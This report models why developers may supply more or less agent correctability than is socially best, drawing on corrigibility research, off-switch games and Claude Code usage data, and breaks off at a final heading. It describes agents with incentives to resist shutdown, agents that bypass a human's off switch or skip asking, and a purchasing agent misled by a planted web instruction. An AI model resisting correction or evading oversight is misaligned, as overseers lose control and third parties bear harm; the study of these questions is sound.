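# Why an AI developer's preferred level of agent correctability may differ from the social optimum

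## What correctability is and who chooses it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take several steps towards a goal someone has given it. For example, a system that finds an invoice, writes to the supplier and files a dispute is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to dispute the invoice is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. It included only products that could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with loosely worded instructions.

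Correctability is how far authorised people can inspect, interrupt, override, shut down or retrain an agent, and how far the agent cooperates when they do. Companies decide much of this when they design and train the agent, with their own revenue, legal exposure and reputation in mind.

Four parties have a stake in the result. The developer is the company that builds the agent, the deployer is the business that puts it into use, and the user is the person who instructs it. A third party is anyone affected who has no contract with the others. Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a debt-collection agent to a dental practice (the deployer). The receptionist (the user) tells the agent to chase overdue bills, and it reports the wrong Maria Lopez to a credit bureau. Ms Lopez, who is not a patient there, is a third party. Roles can overlap. Someone who subscribes to an agent directly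 from its developer is often both user and deployer.

### Three layers of control

An agent's correctability depends on its trained disposition, the controls in the product, and the controls the developer keeps for itself. A developer can supply a lot of one and very little of another.

The trained disposition is the agent's tendency, after training, to accept correction or to work around it. Researchers call an agent with the right disposition "corrigible". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced this notion with a four-part definition. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

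Soares and colleagues (2015) expected agents to resist correction by default. An agent that maximises some objective will usually score better on it by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to keep people away from the off switch even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Rewarding the agent for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose finishing the job scores 10, obeying a shutdown request scores 4, and there is a 50% chance of a request. The agent's expected score is 7, so it would give up as many as 3 points to prevent the request. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 16, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing the button. Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives in this simple case, but none of the schemes that Soares and colleagues examined met all of their conditions for correctability. Nayebi (2026) still uses those conditions as its starting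 definition.

A developer today can also write the disposition down as a rule and train towards it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a document on how they should behave. One of its few absolute prohibitions is on actions that "clearly and substantially undermine" the company's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI models. Deployers and users can change many of Claude's defaults, such as the safety caveats it adds to its answers, but they cannot remove this prohibition. The document is evidence of what the company is aiming for, but testing is needed to find out whether a trained model complies.

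Product controls, which deployers and users operate, include approval prompts before payments, pause buttons, and undo functions. They matter whatever the agent's disposition, because people need a way to reach even a perfectly willing agent in time to stop it.

A developer can control many commercial agents remotely because the agents run on its servers or call a model that runs there. It can monitor activity, revoke a customer's access or update the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up most of this control because anyone can then run a copy.

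The firm whose name is on the agent does not always choose all three. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A firm that builds on another company's model inherits most of the trained disposition and chooses mainly the product controls, and its customers choose among the settings it offers. Outsiders often cannot see these choices. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in the index.

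### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It sorts product designs into five levels by the role they leave to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when called on, while the user plans | Directs the whole workflow |
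| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan; takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the task, seeking advice on the way | Pauses the agent, comments, requests changes; may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or rejects; supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Reads the activity log; has an emergency off switch |

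Their running example is a request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level. At level 1 the user does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises the results. At level 5 the agent returns a finished report with code and charts. The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy.

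The claim is more convincing for capable agents than for weak ones. The developer of a capable agent can always choose to add checks, but few people would want a weak agent with its checks removed. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

Autonomy is also not simply the inverse of correctability. A level 5 agent in a sealed test environment may do nothing that anyone would need to reverse. A level 4 agent may send forty approval prompts a day to someone who approves them all, a problem that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping and leave unresolved. A separate term, effective correctability, is therefore useful for the share of harmful actions that checks actually stop or reverse. When busy people do the approving, that share has to be measured and can't be inferred from the number of controls.

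### Why the maximum is not free

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be nearly useless. An agent's oversight cost is the attention it takes to check and interrupt the agent, plus the resulting delay and unfinished work. This cost affects developers too. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and counts damage to the company's reputation among the harms of unhelpfulness.

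Analyses that weigh control against its drawbacks usually start from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, an agent wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure whether some action would be good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the agent waits, a human who judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent therefore does better by 6 if it leaves the off switch alone. This gain equals the expected loss the human prevents, 0.3 × 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human,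 waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

Suppose instead that the human can make mistakes, and judges correctly with probability *h* whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7*h* − 6(1 − *h*), which is better than acting at once only if *h* is above 7/13, or about 54%. That is a low threshold, but if the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, and that confidence is justified, she has to judge correctly more than 90% of the time for waiting to be better. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

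The model also assumes that taking up her attention loses no value. If the human never errs, asking stops being worthwhile once the loss per question exceeds 6 in the first case, or 1 in the case of the confident agent. Freedman and Gleave conclude that the best agent will sometimes act without asking, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a case close to a developer's problem, in which a designer programs the agent for a customer the designer has never met. The designer can strengthen the agent's incentive to defer by making it less sure of the customer's wishes than the evidence warrants. In their calculations, the agent was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty above that level reduced the agent's value, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions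 to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the off switch with a series of orders. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats the orders as evidence about what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. Following every order is the best policy only if the person's orders always serve her own preferences. Otherwise, the second robot does better on average, and its eventual advantage is larger the worse her orders are.

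That proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In the same paper, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than the blindly obedient robot, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. Adding irrelevant features to the model did no lasting damage. One remedy that worked in simulation was for the robot to obey the first ten orders regardless, check whether its model could explain them, and stay obedient if it could not. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, with robots that judge for themselves as the long-term aim.

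Researchers disagree about what an agent's deference should rest on. In the off-switch game, deference follows from the agent's own calculation, so a flaw in that calculation can remove it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a first version of an advanced system may well contain errors and should accept redirection in spite of them. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most, and eager to learn, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. If these arguments are right, a developer has reason to build in more control than the estimated benefits would justify, because the estimate may be wrong.

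### When each side knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human has all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an agent has some code that will delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth 3 if both are old and 5 if both are new. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

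If the agent always asks, the human must decide using only her own information. She approves on the new system and refuses on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. So a well-meaning agent with a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass the off switch, and she is better off for it. Giving her more information does not reliably make the agent defer more. In a variant of the example, letting her see the full version number led the agent to ask less often, and the average payoff rose again.

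These games last one round, and the agent has exactly the same goals as the human. An agent with slightly wrong goals could bypass her in the same way, and she might be unable to tell the two agents apart. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the result as an argument for giving agents autonomy.

Hidden information can also make oversight fail outright. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the supervisor cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she values the grab at 49 on average and would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts her approval, so it makes the grab without asking.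 If both sides understood a question to mean danger, she would stop the grab. Effective correctability in this case was zero, even though she had a stop button and overseeing the robot carried no penalty for her.

Agents can learn to ask selectively, at least in simulation. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained two language models together, one as the agent and one standing in for the human, on tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and check at the risky steps and mostly not at the others. Because a model overseer does not get tired or bored, the experiment is better evidence about where to put checks than about how well people would perform them.

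### The private optimum and the social optimum

In the off-switch game and most of the models built on it, the agent and the human share a single payoff and no one else is affected. The debt-collection agent is different because the person with the ruined credit record neither bought the agent nor agreed to its use. The harm to that person is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price.

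A smoke alarm in a block of flats shows how an externality can distort a choice. The owner of one flat chooses her alarm's sensitivity. A more sensitive alarm is less likely to miss a fire but more likely to go off over burnt toast. The private optimum is the setting that is best for her, and the social optimum is the setting that is best for everyone in the building, including her. A fire would spread to neighbours whose losses she does not bear, so she may set the alarm too low. But if her alarm also triggers the siren for the whole building, each false alarm at night forces her neighbours outside. She does not bear that disturbance either, so she may well set the alarm too high. Which mistake she makes depends on which spillover is larger and how much of each she ends up bearing herself.

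A developer choosing how correctable to make an agent is in much the same position. Its private optimum is the level best for its own revenue, legal exposure and reputation. The social optimum also includes harm to people like Ms Lopez and benefits that the company cannot charge for, including those lost when an agent stops to ask too often. The questions are how far and in which direction the two levels differ for different kinds of agent, and which liability rules and regulations would bring the developer's choice closer to the social optimum.

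## A model of the developer's choice and society's choice

A developer can choose either more or less correctability than is socially optimal. The model below shows which quantities determine the direction and size of the difference. It is an illustration made for this report. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent. The model follows the standard economic treatment of accidents, in which more care is worthwhile as long as each additional dollar spent on it prevents at least a dollar of expected harm.

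### Society's choice

Let c be effective correctability, which runs from 0, where every harmful action goes through, to 1, where checks stop or reverse all of them. The oversight cost is

A·c²/2

where A measures how expensive oversight is for a given kind of agent. If A is 100, stopping every harmful action costs 50. The numbers can stand for dollars per customer per month.

Because c is squared, each equal increase in c costs more than the one before. Raising c from 0 to 0.01 costs 0.005, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 costs almost 1. For the debt-collection agent, requiring a single confirmation before any report to a credit bureau might bring a large gain at low cost. Having someone reread every routine reminder would cost far more for each mistake caught. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses the same quadratic shape for the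 cost of making AI products safer. This shape is plausible if reviewers start where they do the most good. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends this because an hour spent rechecking reliable software is an hour not spent checking fragile software. A company that placed its approval prompts at random would pay more for its early gains.

Let U be the harm to users (including any harm to the deployer) and T the harm to third parties if nothing stopped the agent. Checks reduce these harms to U(1 − c) and T(1 − c). We separate them because dissatisfied users can pay less or leave, while third parties have neither option. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024), in its chapter on firms, likewise distinguishes victims who are strangers to a firm from those who are its customers.

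Society's total cost is therefore

A·c²/2 + U(1 − c) + T(1 − c)

A small increase in c raises the oversight cost at the rate A·c and lowers harm at the rate U + T. The total is smallest where the two rates are equal, which gives the social optimum:

c* = (U + T)/A

If the harm is so large that this exceeds 1, the best choice is 1.

With A = 100, U = 20 and T = 40, the social optimum is 0.6. Oversight then costs 18 and the remaining harm is 24, for a total of 42. The total would be 60 with no checks and 50 if every harmful action were stopped. In this example society does best to let four in ten harmful actions through, because stopping them would add 32 to the cost of oversight and prevent only 24 of harm.

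### The developer's choice

The developer minimises its own costs, which include only part of society's and some that society does not share:

k·A·c²/2 + mU(1 − c) + lT(1 − c) + R(1 − c) − V·c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The share of users' harm that reaches the developer through demand, as customers pay less or leave |
| l | The internalised share of third-party harm, meaning the fraction that liability turns into a cost for the developer |
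| R | The further reputational loss the developer would suffer if every harmful action went through |
| V | The value to the developer itself of an agent it can fully control |
| k | The weight the developer gives to oversight cost, equal to 1 if it feels the same cost as society |

The weight k rises above 1 when customers would leave for a rival whose agent interrupts them less. It falls below 1 when the developer cannot charge for the full value of the work that oversight prevents. The share l depends on the law and on whether victims can trace the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

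R and V appear only in the developer's costs. If a scandal sends customers to an equally good rival, the developer loses sales but society may lose nothing further. If part of a reputational loss or a benefit of control reflects a gain or loss to other people, that part also belongs in society's total.

Balancing the two rates as before gives the developer's choice:

c = (mU + lT + R + V)/(kA)

again with a ceiling of 1. Comparing this with the social optimum shows when the developer supplies too little control. Below the ceiling, it does so whenever mU + lT + R + V is less than k(U + T). A low l therefore doesn't settle the matter, because a large R can make up for it and a large k can make it worse.

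### Four cases and what they cost

To find the welfare loss, suppose the developer's choice differs from the social optimum by d, so that c = c* + d. Oversight cost changes by A·c*·d + A·d²/2. Harm changes by −(U + T)d, which is the same as −A·c*·d, because U + T = A·c*. Those terms cancel, and the loss that remains is A·d²/2, or

A(c − c*)²/2

The table keeps A = 100, U = 20 and T = 40. R and V are 0 except in the last row.

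| Case | Developer's c | Oversight cost | Harm to users | Harm to third parties | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 0.60 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Weak liability (m = 0.5, l = 0.1, k = 1) | 0.14 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 10.6 |
| Weak liability and impatient customers (m = 0.5, l = 0.1, k = 2) | 0.07 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| Full liability, uncaptured benefits (m = l = 1, k = 0.75) | 0.80 | 32.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
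| Full liability and a reputational loss (m = l = 1, k = 1, R = 30) | 0.90 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Under weak liability the developer acts as if the potential harm were 14 when it is actually 60. Third parties suffer more than twice the harm they would at the social optimum. Fierce competition for impatient customers then halves c again, but it adds only about a third to the welfare loss because there was little control left to remove. With these numbers, liability matters more than impatience. Raising l to 1 with k at 2 would cut the loss from 14.0 to 6.1, while lowering k to 1 with l at 0.1 would cut it only to 10.6.

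In the last two rows, the developer supplies too much control. Third parties are safer than at the social optimum, but those who pay for the extra checking or go without the agent's work bear the loss.

The shortfalls in the table cause larger losses than the excesses because of the numbers chosen. With the social optimum at 0.6, a developer can fall short by up to 0.6 but exceed it by at most 0.4. If total harm were 30 instead of 60, the optimum would be 0.3, and the largest possible excess would cause a loss of 24.5, compared with 4.5 for the largest possible shortfall.

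Distortions can also cancel. Adding a reputational loss of 46 to the weak-liability case leads the developer to choose exactly 0.6, the social optimum. Raising l to 1 would then push its choice to 0.96 and cause a welfare loss of 6.5, even though the old liability rule looked much too weak.

Suppose instead that lawmakers can change only l, with m = 0.5, k = 1 and no reputational loss. The developer still ignores 10 of the harm to users. To reach the social optimum, 10 + 40l must equal 60, so l must be 1.25. The developer would have to pay 125% of the harm it caused to third parties, and the extra 25% would make up for the harm to users that it ignores. Full compensation, with l = 1, would bring c to 0.5 and leave a welfare loss of only 0.5. If k were 2, the required l would be 2.75.

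Better oversight technology does not close the gap by itself, because the developer has little reason to use cheaper checks against harm it does not pay for. If A fell from 100 to 80 in the weak-liability case, the developer would raise c from 0.14 to 0.175 and society's total cost would fall. But the social optimum would rise more, from 0.6 to 0.75, and the welfare loss would grow from 10.6 to 13.2.

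### Published models of the gap

The closest published counterpart to l is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In its model, many companies deploy agents, and each decides how much effort to put into verifying the agents' work. A company that bears only a fraction of the social loss stops verifying too early, and its effort approaches zero as that fraction does. One company's checking also produces tools and precedents that others can use, a spillover that the illustration above omits. The conclusion that companies verify too little assumes that imperfect liability is the only distortion. Elsewhere, the paper combines legal and reputational penalties into a single price on unverified risk. The formula puts no upper limit on that price, so it would also allow for too much verification.

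Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, works through the case of security breaches. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, written α, and how much to spend on defence, written d. Its expected profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how well the firm has organised itself to use it. The term α²/2 is the growing cost of fitting AI into more of the firm's work. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment, α, and falls with defence, d. A breach costs the firm λαθ, where λ measures how damaging breaches are in its industry. Choi assumes that the damage rises with capability because firms give more capable systems wider access before they have controls to contain it.

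If λθ is above 1, the firm maximises profit by spending α(√(λθ) − 1) on defence. Substituting this into the profit formula gives the firm's best level of deployment, θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Suppose that a breach costs outsiders e dollars for every dollar it costs the firm. The firm then bears 1/(1 + e) of the total cost, or half if e is 1. If society can choose both deployment and defence, Choi finds the social optimum by replacing λ with (1 + e)λ. A regulator that controls only deployment has to restrict it further, because the firm will still spend too little on defending each system. The best deployment is then θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ), or zero if this is negative.

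| Industry | λ | e | Firm's deployment | Social optimum, both choices | Social optimum, deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Choi sets θ and μ to 2 and scales λ from IBM's 2024 figures for average breach costs. The values of e are illustrative. The figures for both choices come from putting the same numbers into Choi's formula. The results are not estimates of how much AI these industries deploy or should deploy.

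The financial services row shows why total spending is a poor measure of protection. The firm spends 1.07 on defence and leaves a 63% chance of a breach. At the social optimum it would spend only 0.65, but on a much smaller deployment, and the chance of a breach would be 45%. As AI improves from this level of capability, the firm deploys more, while the socially best deployment keeps falling until θ reaches 2.5.

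In this model, firms never deploy less AI than is socially optimal, because outsiders can only lose from deployment. The attackers in it do not adapt, and the firms do not compete. Choi acknowledges that no dataset records how much authority firms give AI systems as capability rises, so the central assumption remains untested.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds departures in both directions. In its setup, one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, and all of them can pay for extra safety training. Accidents are costly to a firm, so a safer firm can undercut its rivals and take some of their business. The firm counts that business as a gain, though much of it is the rivals' loss, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry.

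They may even exceed the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade. By Tsoy's formula, this takes three firms if their products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and eight if the products are only moderately similar (0.5). The provider, however, may invest too little, because bargaining over access fees gives it only part of the value its safety work creates.

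Tsoy's main welfare measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model leaves out harm to third parties. Investment above the optimum under that measure could therefore still be below the social optimum. Business won from rivals has much the same effect here as V has in the illustration, because it rewards the firm for safety without an equal gain to society.

### How much an agent should do without review

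Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without human review. They describe a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread one page would probably make one bad order.

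Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before errors spread. A further number, β, measures how quickly they spread as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

An increase in a saves review costs at the rate r and adds harm at the rate h + 2βha. Setting the two equal gives

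a = (r − h)/(2βh)

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least as large as r, people should review everything. With β = 1.5 and harm equal to 80% of the review cost, the agent should take about 8% of its actions without review.

The book's low-stakes example gives an unreviewed share of 0.78 when harm (h) is a third of the review cost (r), but the formula gives 0.67. A share of 0.78 corresponds to harm of 30% of the review cost. Darapaneni and colleagues also write that full autonomy, or reviewing nothing, is not worthwhile when errors spread. Their own formula makes it optimal if the harm is small enough, which with β = 1.5 means h is at most a quarter of r.

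The formula assumes that review prevents all harm from the actions reviewed and that every review costs the same. If reviewers catch only 70% of the bad actions they review, reviewing half of all actions makes effective correctability at most about 0.35, unless they can pick out the risky actions to review. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters, and that a complete account would subtract the benefits an agent's actions bring to outsiders.

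The model also assumes that a single organisation bears all the harm. If outsiders bear part of it, the organisation may review far fewer actions. Suppose h is 80% of r but half of the harm falls on outsiders. The organisation then acts as if h were 40% of r and leaves 50% of actions unreviewed instead of 8%. If it is liable for only a quarter of the harm, it reviews nothing.

### What a single number hides

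**Who holds the control.** A value of 0.6 could describe a stop button on the receptionist's screen or a remote shutdown that only the developer can use. V is likely to be larger for the remote shutdown. The two may also protect different people. Suppose the stop button prevents 80% of the harm to users but only 20% of the harm to third parties, because the receptionist has little reason to notice a mistake about Ms Lopez. With U = 20 and T = 40, it prevents 24 of the 60. Remote monitoring that prevented 20% of the harm to users and 50% of the harm to third parties would also prevent 24, so both have an average effectiveness of 0.4. But third parties still suffer 32 with the stop button, compared with 20 under remote monitoring.

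Even within one organisation, the person who checks the AI's work may have different aims from the employer. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker decides how much to rely on AI based on what they personally stand to gain or lose, while the institution cares about the quality of the result. The conflict remains when the worker can delegate part of a task instead of all or none of it.

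Control may also depend on two companies. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a general developer makes a product somewhat safe, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. Suppose each earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount it adds. Each adds 1, so the final level is 2. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 1.8, the general developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will still find it worthwhile to meet the standard. Safety falls to 1.8, the general developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, and the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36. The drop in safety depends on the model's assumptions, and Tsoy does not find it with a different cost function and competing firms. Still, the same target can produce different results depending on which company has to meet it.

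*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) sets a system's level of automation by the worst of three factors: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. An excellent override is of little use if nobody notices the problem for an hour, and averaging the three factors would hide that weakness.

Control can also vary over time, which a fixed c cannot represent. *Minimal Oversight* lets the amount of delegation vary by type of task and from one period to the next. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control* (2026), a simulated policy hands control to a human more readily after incidents and returns it to the AI during quiet periods. This policy scored better on the study's combined measure of quality, risk and cost than leaving either the AI or the human permanently in charge.

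A T of 40 could mean a steady stream of small losses or a rare catastrophe, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 40,000. The formula gives a recommended level of 0.6 in both cases, but a developer with 10,000 in assets can pay only a quarter of the catastrophic loss. Even if the law makes the developer fully liable, l cannot exceed 0.25, and with m = k = 1 the developer chooses 0.30.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The winner and the loser would both suffer if the system proved unsafe, so that loss, however large, cancels out when a company compares winning with losing. Under the proposed remedy, the leading company would post money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not a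 disaster followed.

An average can also overstate how well checks work against the worst cases. Suppose that 99 harmful actions would each cause 1 unit of harm and another would cause 101. Checks that stop only the 99 smaller ones have an effective correctability of 0.99 by count, but they prevent less than half of the harm. The illustration avoids this problem only by assuming checks work equally well against minor and severe harm.

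Calculating the social optimum requires an estimate of T, the harm to third parties. If a regulator sets c directly and its estimate of T is wrong by x, the welfare loss is x²/(2A), as long as c stays between 0 and 1. An error of 20 in either direction reduces welfare by 2, and an error of 40 reduces it by 8. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) identifies the regulator's lack of knowledge about harm as the reason regulation does not reduce risk by the right amount.

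With liability for actual harm, the regulator doesn't have to make the estimate, but the developer still does. A developer that believes T is 20 when it is 40 will choose 0.4 even if m, l and k are all 1. Companies can misjudge losses that are entirely their own. Srivastava and Sah describe how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, after a faulty software update reactivated old code. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's own capital, so a low internalised share is a poor explanation for its weak controls.

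## What customers pay for: autonomy, speed and fewer interruptions

Users usually want an agent because it saves them time, and they lose some of that time whenever it stops to check with them. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) felt that approving each action defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A developer that removes these approval steps has a better product to sell.

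Whether removing approval prompts also makes society better off depends on who bears the risk. Suppose reading a prompt carefully takes 20 seconds, which costs a user whose time is worth $60 an hour about 33 cents. One prompt in 1,000 would lead to a $200 loss for her. Careful reading then saves her at most 20 cents per prompt, so she is better off clicking through. If the same action would also cost outsiders $300, reading saves 50 cents in total and is better for society. If it would cost outsiders only $50, reading saves 25 cents in total, and clicking through is better for society too.

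The numbers are invented, and a real user has to guess the odds and the size of the loss. The time spent reading prompts is easier to notice. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If a prompt appeared every two minutes and took 20 seconds to read, reading prompts would take up 3 hours and 20 minutes of that.

Some pricing ties the seller's revenue directly to an agent's autonomy. The seller of Fin, a customer-service agent, charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolves, and nothing if the customer asks for a human. The seller is still paid when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to staff, so human involvement doesn't always eliminate the fee. The pricing also rewards the seller for providing an agent that works.

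### How Claude Code users stopped approving each action

The most detailed public evidence on what users choose comes from Anthropic's own records. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company tracked how people's habits changed with experience, at a time when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

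Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but approvals were on by default, so part of the shift may be users changing the setting to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correcting.

Users interrupt agents mainly to get the work they wanted. Of the five reasons for interrupting that Anthropic lists, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five is specifically about preventing harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 people who program with agents. Of these, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because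 it had changed more than they asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

Approval is also only one kind of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it live and review its work afterwards. Later review is enough for most actions if most can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude classified each call on its own, without seeing what happened next, and about half of the calls came from software engineering. The irreversible share would probably be higher for a dental practice's debt-collection agent, because it sends messages that can't be taken back.

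By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had chosen to be asked for permission less often or not at all. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program to run.

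On August 14, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

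At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Adoption was voluntary, so busier teams may account for some of the difference, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Still, if even a modest part of the 25% is a real effect, customers will pay for it. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the classifier uses. This suggests that a developer may itself pay for a check that removes interruptions.

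### What other agents offer

Other products vary widely in how easily a user can step in. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. Four others run autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all of a customer's agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

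Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, offer little chance to intervene mid-task. After sending a request to Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, the user has no easy way to steer the agent until it finishes. Browser agents that ask permission tend to do so only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Command-line agents ask more often, before they edit files or run commands.

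The Index records what is documented about agents rather than how they behave, so an agent may have a stop button that the documentation doesn't mention. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers ran no experiments, the entries describe products as they stood on December 31, 2025, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

Demand for uninterrupted work could explain why browser agents check with users so rarely. It does little to explain a missing stop button, because the button takes none of the user's time unless they press it. Developers more likely leave it out because building and documenting it takes effort and wins few sales.

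### Why approvals can stop so little

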